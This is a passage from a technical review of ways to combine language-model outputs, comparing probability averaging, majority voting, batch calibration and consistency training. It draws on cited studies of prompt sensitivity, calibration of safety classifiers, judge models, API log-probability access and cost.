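In Seleznyov and colleagues' tests, batch calibration significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. The researchers then removed examples from each task until the most common label made up 90% of those left. Accuracy means little on such data, because a model that always gives that label scores 90%. They instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for labels unrelated to the right answers. The table gives each method's average rank on this measure among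 five methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Models with significantly lower spread | Average rank, original data | Average rank, 90% one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with two examples | (baseline) | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Averaging over five formats | 4 of 8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

(The fifth method, sensitivity-aware decoding, swaps random tokens into the input and penalizes labels that are sensitive to the change. It ranked last both times.)

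Batch calibration did worse than the ordinary prompt on the unbalanced data, though it still ranked about the same as averaging. Seleznyov and colleagues advise accounting for the expected label proportions when calibrating. This matters for tasks such as finding a few abusive posts among thousands of harmless ones.

Fine-tuning had an advantage over the others because it used labelled examples from the same tasks. It raised accuracy the most but barely changed the spread, which rose for one model. Training on many layouts was evidently not enough to make a model ignore layout.

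### Reading the probabilities or the text

The researchers also compared two ways of getting an answer from a single prompt. One method picked the option with the highest probability, and the other let the model write its answer with greedy decoding and checked whether the text matched the correct answer. For all eight models, accuracy varied more between formats with written answers. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B, which averaged 55% accuracy with a standard deviation of 16 points for written answers, and 66% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for option probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B had 63% accuracy with both methods, but the standard deviation was 5.5 points for written answers and 3 for probabilities.

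The scoring method probably caused some of this instability. Written answers had to match the correct answer exactly after some cleanup, so a correct choice in an unexpected form counted as an error. Hua and colleagues found nearly the reverse with a Gemma 2 model. Its accuracy varied widely when they compared option probabilities, but hardly changed when a judge model evaluated its written answers. Comparing probabilities is more stable than strict text matching in Seleznyov and colleagues' data, but not necessarily more stable than a careful reading of the text.

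For long maths solutions, which have no short list of options, Seleznyov and colleagues found that the better decoding strategy depended on the model. The worse one could be twice as sensitive to format.

### Voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

Providers of commercial models don't always reveal label probabilities, so averaging them may not be possible. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues replaced the average with a majority vote over formats. Their budget limited them to ten of the 52 tasks.

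| Model | Accuracy, one format | Accuracy, vote | Spread, one format | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.741 | 0.742 | 0.045 | 0.028 |

The vote cut the average spread by 44% for GPT-4.1 and by 38% for DeepSeek V3. It helped in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When the model saw only one format, a few tasks had above-average spreads of 8 to 10 points.

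Seleznyov and colleagues think the vote kept accuracy steady because one bad format can't shift the most common answer as easily as it shifts an average. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because they didn't run averaging on these two models and they report no vote results for the eight open ones.

The larger models were also much less sensitive to format. On the same ten tasks, the spread with one format was 0.161 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.190 for Qwen 2.5 7B, about four to six times as large as for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Averaging might have preserved accuracy on GPT-4.1 just as well. Some of the reduction in spread would occur under any combining rule, because using several formats together evens out the differences between them.

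### Why prompts aren't like sampled explanations

In the EASE study, averaging over sampled explanations beat a majority vote in every comparison. Averaging over prompt formats, however, was less accurate than using a single prompt. Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of this contrast, although none of these studies tests that explanation.

One difference is the baseline. The majority vote in the EASE study counted sampled labels, and averaging improved on it mostly by removing sampling noise. A greedy answer to a single prompt has no sampling noise, so averaging over formats can improve on it only by evening out the effects of the formats.

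The other is that explanations sampled from one prompt all come from the same distribution, while prompts differ in quality. A nonsensical explanation affects only one input, because the model writes new ones for the next question. A format stays the same for the whole dataset, so one that pushes the model toward Yes adds the same error to the average on thousands of inputs.

An average over formats also has no natural target, because the value it approaches as formats are added depends on which collection of formats was chosen. An average over explanations does have one, since it approaches the model's overall probability for a label under that prompt as explanations are added.

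Prompts that differ only in the order of their examples fall in between. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to classify table rows using up to 1,024 labelled rows in the prompt. To classify a new row, they shuffle the labelled rows into five random orders and add up each label's probabilities across the orders. They call this weighted majority voting, but it picks the same label as averaging the probabilities. Random orders all come from the same distribution, as sampled explanations do, so a consistently bad prompt is less of a worry than with hand-written formats.

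However, Dong and colleagues do not report a comparison with a plain count of votes. With 512 labelled rows, their model averaged 75.3% accuracy and the original Qwen model averaged 60.1%. That gap mainly reflects the extra training and does not show how much averaging across prompts contributed.

### Better probabilities without better labels

Sometimes a developer needs the probability itself, for example to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The predicted probabilities should then be well calibrated, meaning that they closely match the actual frequencies. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how averaging over prompts affects calibration.

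In one study, seven models that accept both images and text labeled content as unsafe (U) or safe (S) in response to 15 prompts with the same meaning. The data were 2,037 images from the benchmark UnsafeBench and 4,031 pairs of an image and a written request from the benchmark HoliSafe-Bench. The study used the probability that the first token was U, rescaled so that the probabilities of U and S added up to one.

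For the same input, the standard deviation of this probability across prompts averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were also overconfident. With a typical prompt, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

Weng and colleagues score the probabilities in two ways. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct label. Confident mistakes raise it sharply, since −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. To compute expected calibration error, they group inputs with similar predicted probabilities and compare each group's average prediction with the share that was unsafe. If 65% of the images with predictions near 0.90 are unsafe, that group's error is 25 points. The expected calibration error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by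 group size.

On negative log-likelihood, averaging can never do worse than the prompts do on average. With *K* prompts that give the correct label probabilities *p*₁ to *p<sub>K</sub>*, Jensen's inequality guarantees that

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(-\log p_k\right)$$

If two prompts give the correct label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their average log loss is 2.31, but the log loss of their average probability, 0.5, is only 0.69. The loss is lower because averaging removes the second prompt's confident error, even though a probability of 0.5 doesn't identify the correct label.

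In practice, averaging did better than this guarantee. The average over 15 prompts had a lower negative log-likelihood than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and a lower calibration error in 10, even though the researchers used the test labels to pick the best prompt.

Averaging helped much less with telling unsafe content from safe content. AUROC here is the chance that a random unsafe input gets a higher score than a random safe one. By this measure, the best single prompt beat the average in all 14 combinations, and the average beat the median prompt in only nine. Most of the improvement in the probabilities therefore came from reducing the model's confidence. This is compatible with Seleznyov and colleagues' finding that averaging can lower accuracy, because a method can produce better probabilities but slightly worse labels.

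When Weng and colleagues applied batch calibration to one of their prompts, it improved negative log-likelihood in nine of the 14 combinations and calibration error in five. The average over prompts had a lower negative log-likelihood in all 14. With two labels, batch calibration moves the boundary between them but leaves the scores of different inputs as far apart as before, so it can reduce a bias toward one label without making the model less overconfident.

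### When some labelled data are available

Labels make it possible to correct the probabilities directly. Weng and colleagues used the UnsafeBench training set to fit a function that turns a model's score into a better estimate. They usually used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another. They corrected the average and, separately, a single prompt, choosing the pair of prompt and correction that worked best on the training data. The table gives results averaged over the seven models, with negative log-likelihood before calibration error.

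| Method | Prompts per input | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, picked at random | 1 | 1.218 / 0.212 | 1.528 / 0.249 |
| Average | 15 | 0.624 / 0.109 | 0.743 / 0.163 |
| Best prompt with correction | 1 | 0.546 / 0.042 | 0.680 / 0.133 |
| Average with correction | 15 | 0.566 / 0.049 | 0.651 / 0.097 |
| Always 0.403 | 0 | 0.666 / 0.022 | 0.685 / 0.026 |

On test data from the same benchmark, a single corrected prompt had a lower negative log-likelihood than the corrected average for all seven models, with a fifteenth as many model calls. On HoliSafe-Bench, without any refitting, the corrected average did better for six of the seven. A prompt that suits one dataset may not suit another, and averaging reduces the reliance on any single prompt.

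The last row is a constant baseline that gives every input the same probability, the share of unsafe images in the training set. It has the lowest calibration error on both benchmarks even though it doesn't distinguish between inputs, so calibration error is a poor guide on its own. More worryingly for averaging, the constant also had a lower negative log-likelihood than the uncorrected average for five of the seven models on HoliSafe-Bench.

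A better probability doesn't guarantee a sensible decision threshold either. Weng and colleagues set thresholds to wrongly flag 5% of safe training images. At these thresholds, the uncorrected average wrongly flagged 6.0% of the safe test images in UnsafeBench but 17.4% of the safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench. The corrected average also wrongly flagged 17.4% in HoliSafe-Bench. A platform would have to check the false alarm rate on its own content.

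Unsafe content makes up about 40% of these benchmarks but is usually much rarer in practice. Weng and colleagues therefore reweighted the data so that only 5% of inputs were unsafe, and compared the average with the prompt that had the lowest negative log-likelihood in training. Averaging still had a significantly lower negative log-likelihood in 12 of the 14 combinations. Its calibration error was significantly lower in ten and higher in four, so the advantage in calibration depends partly on how common each label is.

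Disagreement between prompts can also indicate that a label is more likely to be wrong. With Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the prompts gave the wrong label 16.6% of the time for the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least, and 45.8% of the time for the tenth whose scores varied most. But the entropy of the averaged probability, which can be calculated directly from the average, usually worked better than this variation for deciding which inputs to set aside.

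Averaging helps calibration in other settings too. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies it to OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from written instructions. Averaging over 20 rewordings of each instruction reduced calibration error on all three task sets, and more rewordings generally reduced it further.

*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) compares three ways of combining variants, taking the highest single probability, averaging, and using a majority rule, mainly with an older model, Flan-T5-large. Combining the variants improved performance and calibration in each setting. But this majority rule adds up the probabilities of the predicted labels, so prompts that produce higher probabilities count for more. In the earlier example, with five answers at 0.55 against four at 0.95, it would pick the label with four, as averaging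 does. The comparison therefore can't show whether a plain vote is better or worse than averaging.

### Weighting or dropping poor prompts

If a bad prompt can spoil an average, one remedy is to give that prompt less weight, as EASE does with poor explanations, or to drop it. Choosing the weights is difficult, especially without labelled data.

Weng and colleagues compared 13 rules that need no labels. The plain average had the lowest negative log-likelihood in 12 of the 14 combinations. This table shows five of the rules, with their average rank among the 13.

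| Rule | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.86 |
| Average with more weight for confident prompts | 2.36 |
| Average without the highest and lowest probability | 3.07 |
| Average of the log odds | 9.79 |
| Median probability | 11.07 |

Dropping the extremes didn't help, perhaps because the rule drops them separately for each input. This removes unusual scores but can't filter out a prompt that does badly on the whole dataset. Averaging the log odds, which is the geometric version of averaging, ranked poorly, consistent with the earlier point that a single extreme probability can dominate the result.

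With two labels and 15 prompts, the median is above 0.5 exactly when most of the prompts favor U, so it gives the same label as an argmax vote. But the median's last place is based on negative log-likelihood, which scores the probability and not the label, and the median is usually overconfident when most prompts are. The ranking therefore doesn't show which rule labels more inputs correctly.

With labelled data, a developer can rank the prompts and keep only the best. For two Qwen models on both benchmarks, Weng and colleagues ranked the prompts by their negative log-likelihood in training and averaged the top-ranked ones. The mean negative log-likelihood fell from 1.208 with one prompt to 0.890 with three, 0.780 with seven and about 0.681 with 13 to 15. Keeping nearly all the prompts therefore worked best on average. The larger model, however, did best with the top five on UnsafeBench and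 the top three on HoliSafe-Bench.

Ranking prompts by negative log-likelihood can be misleading. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the prompt with the lowest negative log-likelihood in training was the worst classifier of the 15. Under this prompt, the Qwen model mislabelled 58.7% of the training images, compared with 30.8% under the median prompt. The prompt scored well because fewer of its mistakes were confident. Weights based on this measure would have favored a prompt that a developer should drop. Checking the prompt's accuracy on the same labelled sample would have shown how poorly it classified.

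When the researchers instead chose the single prompt that caught the most unsafe images in training at a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 30.7% of the unsafe images in the UnsafeBench test set. Averaging over 15 prompts caught 29.7%, with nearly the same false alarm rate.

More elaborate methods learn a weight for every prompt. Weng and colleagues cite BayesPE, which fits the weights to labelled validation data, and a later extension that lets the weights depend on the type of image, but they tested neither. Learned weights would also have to outperform the simpler option of correcting one good prompt, which did better than the corrected average when the test data resembled the training data.

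A developer who has no labels can at least use more prompts. In Weng and colleagues' data, typical sets of three prompts achieved 60% of the improvement in negative log-likelihood that all 15 did, sets of five achieved 76%, and sets of seven achieved 83%. Some sets of three did much worse than others, which again shows the risk of including a bad prompt in a small ensemble.

Prompts can also be combined during training, so that users need only one. Flip-Flop Consistency, a training method from Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), takes the majority vote over 4 to 15 variants of a prompt as the target label and trains the model to give that label under every variant. It also pulls the predictions from less confident and dissenting variants toward those of the confident majority. Over 11 datasets, this increased agreement between variants. The method needs no correct labels, so where most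 variants share a mistake, it would presumably train the model to make that mistake more consistently.

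## When does averaging fail, and what does it need to run?

Averaging can't correct an error that every answer shares, and extra samples only make the wrong outcome more certain. Suppose the correct answer has probability *p*₁ and some wrong answer has a higher probability *p<sub>k</sub>*. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that a majority vote over *N* samples then picks the correct answer with probability at most

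$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

With probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, this limit is 66% for nine samples and 5% for 64. The limit is loose when there are few samples, since the true chance with nine is 17%. Averaging is less noisy than voting, so it usually settles on the same wrong label sooner.

### Errors that every answer shares

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing at least 64 answers per question from each of two small models. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen 2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. On the worst question for Qwen, voting lowered the chance of a right answer by 47 percentage points.

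Yet voting raised overall accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. When a model's most common answer is wrong, a single sample is still occasionally right by chance, and voting removes that chance. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so voting was bound to do worse than a single sample on many of them. Voting can't correct a model on questions that are too hard for it, but these figures are no reason to prefer a single sample.

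Larger models make shared errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question, which 53 students in a graduate course had collected. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were slightly more accurate.

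The students wrote their own prompts, so Ding's data also show whether errors persist when the wording changes. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, meaning that at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right. Only two or three students tried a typical question, so some of these errors might not have persisted across more prompts.

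In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested the newer models GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, reordering its options or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. A consistency score of 1 means that the model gave the same answer to the original and all its variants. The error rates below are calculated from their counts.

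| Consistency score | Share of all cases | Share of all errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 89.7% | 60.2% | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 10.3% | 39.8% | 33.7% |

In 77.7% of the consistent errors, all the variants gave the same wrong answer. These cases make up about 47% of all errors, and no way of combining those variants could have corrected them. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as consistent ones. Most errors occurred among consistent answers largely because most answers were consistent.

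Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the same items, 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. Hard questions would produce some of this overlap, and so would mistakes in the answer key, because two models that answered correctly would both be marked wrong. But if the key is right, adding a second model from another company gives little protection against shared errors.

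A model can also give the same answer every time and be completely wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times for the top 20 borderline genes. The reference list came from a standard statistical program. The scores below are Jaccard indices, which divide the number of genes two lists share by the number that appear in either.

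| Model | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If both lists had 20 genes, GPT-5.2's score means it found about five of the right ones. Claude also scored zero on two easier selection tasks, and on another task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. It may have failed to read the table properly, and ten identical runs would not reveal that failure.

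### When a confident minority wins

In an average, a few confident explanations or one outlier prompt format can outweigh a less confident majority. This helps only if confidence indicates which of the conflicting answers is right. Bahuguna tested this with Qwen, measuring confidence as the log-probability margin between the chosen option and its strongest alternative. Across the whole benchmark, the margin was above 10 for 82.0% of correct answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. But between correct and wrong answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to 2.2). Confidence therefore helped identify easier questions but did not detectably help in choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues did find that confidence was somewhat useful within questions, so this result may not apply to every model or measure of confidence.

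Geometric averaging is more exposed to this problem. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) use a weighted version to combine scores from several judge models. They warn that one near-zero probability can drastically lower the combined score unless that judge has very little weight. Setting a minimum probability limits this effect. In the earlier example, where a single probability of 0.00001 outweighed eight of 0.8, raising the low value to 0.01 makes label A win by a wide margin.

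Pooling can also be worse than using one good judge. In Liu and colleagues' main test, pooling six small judges with equal weights gave an average rank correlation of 0.304 with human scores, while the best single judge, picked with hindsight for each dataset and scale, reached 0.341. Learning a separate weight for each judge and example raised the correlation to 0.383, but this requires human-scored training data. Its lead over the best single judge became statistically significant only after they added six more combinations of dataset and scale.

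### When the probabilities are already near 0 or 1

After a long explanation, averaging and voting nearly always pick the same label. The very large margins that Althoubi cites come from Bahuguna's tests of Qwen, whose explanations were about 600 tokens long on average. Of the answers that disagreed with the most common one, at least three-quarters had margins above 10, which means the second most likely label had a probability below 0.00005.

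This near-certainty mostly reflects what the explanation has already stated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that as models that read both images and text reason, the probability of their final answer rises at nearly the same rate whether that answer is right or wrong. The more often the reasoning mentions the answer, the higher that probability becomes.

Judge models show the same narrowing on a smaller scale. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the most probable score with the average score, both with and without the judge writing an explanation before it scores. The table covers judges that rate one reply at a time on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two replies. The spread is the average standard deviation of the score probabilities, with the scale running from 0 to 1.

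| Judge | Explanation first? | Spread | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.039 | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.103 | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.060 | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.101 | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Leaving out the explanation increased averaging's gain from 2.3 to 4.0 points for GPT-4o and from 3.1 to 7.1 points for Llama. But leaving it out doesn't always help. When Prometheus 2, a small judge model, had to say which of two replies was better, its accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without the explanation.

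Another option is to read the probabilities before the model has stated its answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cutting off Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning at 90% of its length and then asking for the answer. This produced graded probabilities, and accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning. The experiment was about confidence in single answers, so it remains unknown whether averaging these earlier probabilities would beat a vote.

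Bahuguna also points to a signal that requires no probabilities. Iwase and colleagues cut off a chain of reasoning and had the model write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, correct chains led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones.

### Weighting whole answers is a different method

In their original self-consistency study, Wang and colleagues also weighted votes by probability, and it didn't help. But they used the probability of the entire response, explanation included. For a response of *K* tokens, the length-adjusted weight was

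$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)$$

which is the geometric average of its token probabilities. The table shows the accuracy of PaLM-540B on grade-school maths and on common-sense questions.

| Method | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 80.7% |
| Sum of length-adjusted weights | 74.1% | 80.7% |
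| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9% | 76.2% |
| Average length-adjusted weight per response | 22.1% | 52.1% |

Wang and colleagues found that the length-adjusted weights were very similar, so the weighted sum was nearly a majority vote. Raw probabilities instead differ too much. If two responses are each 100 tokens long, and their tokens have typical probabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, the first response gets over 400 times as much weight. A single response can then decide the result, which probably explains why accuracy fell most of the way back to that of one greedy answer. The last method divides by the number of responses that gave each answer, so it ignores how common the answer was.

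These weights depend very little on the label's probability. For example, if an explanation has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, and is followed by a one-token label, the length-adjusted weight is 0.794 when the label's probability is 0.60 and 0.803 when it is 0.95. Averaging label probabilities would use 0.60 or 0.95 directly.

Raw weights also count the explanation's probability twice. A probable explanation already turns up more often in the sample, and the weight then favors it again. For a label *y*, the two methods estimate different sums over all explanations *e*:

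$$\text{Raw weighting: } \sum_e p(e,y \mid x)^2 \qquad \text{Averaging: } \sum_e p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,e)$$

The result of 74.1% against 74.4% is therefore not evidence against averaging label probabilities. (Averaging might not have helped on these maths problems either, since the explanations usually end by working out the answer.)

### Answers with no fixed list of labels

Averaging and voting require possible answers that are known in advance or at least repeat across samples. When a model writes computer commands, two differently worded samples can do the same thing. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that with five samples per command, voting produced no single winner 86% of the time. They instead scored each sampled command by its average or lowest token probability and kept the one with the highest score, without averaging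 across samples.

With ten samples from CodeLlama 34B, the success rate was higher than with voting on an online shopping task (24.6% vs. 18.0%) and a household game (25.2% vs. 20.5%). The gain on commands, from 28.7% to 30.0%, was smaller than the variation between runs. The larger gain on shopping is also uncertain because the test had only 50 requests.

*PiCSAR* (2025) ranks sampled chains of reasoning by the probability the model assigns to the reasoning and the answer. Chains tended to be more accurate when more of their sentences raised confidence in the final answer. Weak models sometimes write long, rambling responses with very low total probabilities, so *PiCSAR* includes a length-adjusted version for them.

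### Which providers return token probabilities?

A developer who runs an open-weight model can read every label probability. With commercial models, access depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the output format.

OpenAI's reference page for its main API, *Create a model response*, lists an option to include log probabilities with the output text. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user confirms that requesting the 20 most probable tokens works with GPT-4.1 nano. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for class labels reports that these two models returned the probabilities with Structured Outputs off, but an empty list with it on. Many classification programs need this setting because it forces replies to follow a fixed format.

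Google has moved in the other direction. It introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). A developer later found that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). A reply on Google's forum said that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

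Anthropic offers a version of its API that accepts requests written for OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this version ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty, so developers who use it can't average label probabilities. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1, so they can't decode the labels greedily for an argmax vote either.

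If a closed model returns only text, a smaller open model can score that text. Wang, Prasad and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to score GPT-4's actions, and on the shopping task this gained up to 4 points over voting. However, the resulting probabilities reflect the smaller model's confidence, not GPT-4's.

### Long labels, missing labels and normalization

Averaging is simplest when every label is one token. For a longer label, the model's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to be lower for labels with many tokens. *Flip-Flop Consistency* uses length-normalized scores to offset this, but they can overcorrect. Suppose the one-token label "neutral" has a probability of 0.50. "Contradiction" takes two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.40 and the second with 0.99, because little else could follow. The full probability of "contradiction" is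 0.396, but its length-normalized score is the square root of that, 0.63, which is higher than the score for "neutral". Short codes such as A, B and C avoid this problem, though the model's preference for certain letters can then affect the answer.

An API that returns only the most probable tokens may also leave out some labels. Bahuguna's provider returned five tokens per position, and in 261 of 12,672 answers (2%), fewer than two of the four option letters were among them. Such gaps occur mostly when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability. A missing label's probability can't be higher than the lowest one listed, so a developer can compute the totals twice, once with zero for each missing label and once with that upper limit. If the lowest listed probability is 0.002, nine explanations can add at most 0.018 to a missing label's total. This rarely matters for an ordinary average,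 but a geometric average changes a great deal depending on whether the missing value was 0.002 or 0.0000001.

The problem is worse with many classes. If there are 77 topics and the list holds 20 tokens, at least 57 labels will be missing every time.

Normalization, which rescales the label probabilities to add up to one, can change which label has the highest average. In this invented example, most of the probability after the first two explanations goes to words that aren't labels.

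| Explanation | Yes, raw | No, raw | Yes, normalized | No, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **0.340** | **0.610** | **1.93** | **1.07** |

Raw probabilities give the first two explanations almost no influence, while normalization gives all three the same total influence. Liu and colleagues normalize over the allowed scores. Normalizing makes sense if the model was going to answer in different words, but less so if the explanation left it unable to answer. When the labels already have nearly all the probability, as in most lines of the firefighter example, the two methods give nearly the same result.

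### Drawing labels when the probabilities are hidden

Without access to the probabilities, a developer can estimate them by sampling. The program keeps an explanation fixed, asks for the label *M* times, and uses each label's share of the draws in place of its probability. In the notation used earlier for *N* explanations, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{NM}$$

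With one draw per explanation, each share is either 0 or 1, so adding the shares is the same as counting votes. More draws per explanation reduce only the second term, the noise from sampling the label. In the example with Var(*q*) = 0.09 and E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = 0.15, nine explanations give a variance of 0.027 with one draw each, 0.013 with five, and 0.010 with the exact probabilities.

A majority vote over 18 explanations also has a variance of 0.013. So 36 extra label draws are worth as much here as nine extra explanations with their labels. For a fixed budget, the best number of draws per explanation is roughly

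$$M^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_e}{c_l}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}}$$

where *c<sub>e</sub>* is the cost of writing an explanation and *c<sub>l</sub>* is the cost of drawing a label. If an explanation costs ten times as much, four draws are best. If the costs are equal, which can happen when the prompt is long and the explanation short, the formula gives 1.3, so the money is better spent on more explanations. And if the explanation has already settled the label, every draw will be the same.

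Sampling several labels from one explanation is harder with models that reason before every reply. Anthropic turns thinking on by default for Claude 5 models, so a request for only the label may start a new round of hidden reasoning. The sampled labels then no longer share one complete explanation, and some of their variation comes from differences in the hidden reasoning.

### Cost per item

Reading label probabilities adds almost no cost when the API returns them, because the model computes them anyway. The expense comes from the extra explanations or prompts. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, an explanation has 50, a label has one, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

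| Method | Cost relative to one label without an explanation |
|---|---|
| Nine explanations, prompt read once | 2.1 |
| Nine explanations, nine separate requests | 10.1 |
| Fifteen prompt variants, no explanations | 15 |

Being able to reuse the prompt therefore matters more than whether you average or vote. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request and doesn't support prompt caching, although Anthropic's own software libraries do. Quality weights like those in EASE add another request for each explanation, which is why EASE's lead over voting narrowed in the equal-compute test.

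Averaging takes many more tokens when the model reasons at length. Bahuguna tried to extend the GPQA study to reasoning models on a paid service. In a trial on eight questions, Qwen3.5 9B never finished an answer within 4,096 tokens and finished only 59% of the time within 8,192. At 8,000 tokens per answer, producing one label from nine samples would take 72,000 output tokens.

Stopping early reduces the number of answers needed. In the original GPQA study, Bahuguna drew eight answers per question and went on to 64 only if fewer than three-quarters of them agreed. For Qwen, this took about 40 answers per question on average, and accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% when always using 64. Agreement predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but it was good enough for identifying when more votes were unlikely to change the answer.

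### Training a model to be consistent

Flip-Flop Consistency moves the computation needed to combine prompts into training, so each item then needs only one call. Hejabi and colleagues tested it on two models with 3 billion parameters. Over 11 datasets, the chance that two prompt variants produced the same label rose by 11.6 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 and 14.2 for Llama 3.2. The average F1 score rose by 8.9 and 8.0 points, respectively.

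The gains depended on whether the majority label was usually right. The table shows Qwen's results, in percent, on five of the datasets before and after training.

| Dataset | Average F1 | Agreement between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 (inference) | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3 → 78.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 77.9 → 81.6 | 85.1 → 93.4 |
| CommitmentBank (inference) | 31.7 → 31.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
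| WiC (word meanings) | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 87.0 |

In the last three rows, the model became more consistent but not meaningfully more accurate, and on two datasets its accuracy fell slightly. Hejabi and colleagues report that the original model's majority labels were also least reliable on these datasets.

Most of the benefit came from the majority vote. Training on the majority label alone, without the step that aligns less confident prompts with more confident ones, raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. Swarm distillation, an older method that in effect pulls every prompt's probabilities toward their average, lowered agreement by 0.4 points and raised F1 by only 1.4. This fits the evidence that poor prompts can spoil an average, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

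The trained Qwen model also did better on tasks it hadn't trained on, with higher F1 in 74 of 80 pairs of training and test datasets and an average gain of 7.6 points. Since this gain is nearly as large as the one on the training tasks, much of what the model learned was probably how to respond to this style of prompt. The researchers did not test larger models or free-form answers. The method requires access to the model's weights or a suitable fine-tuning service. After training, disagreement between prompts may also be a weaker sign of errors.
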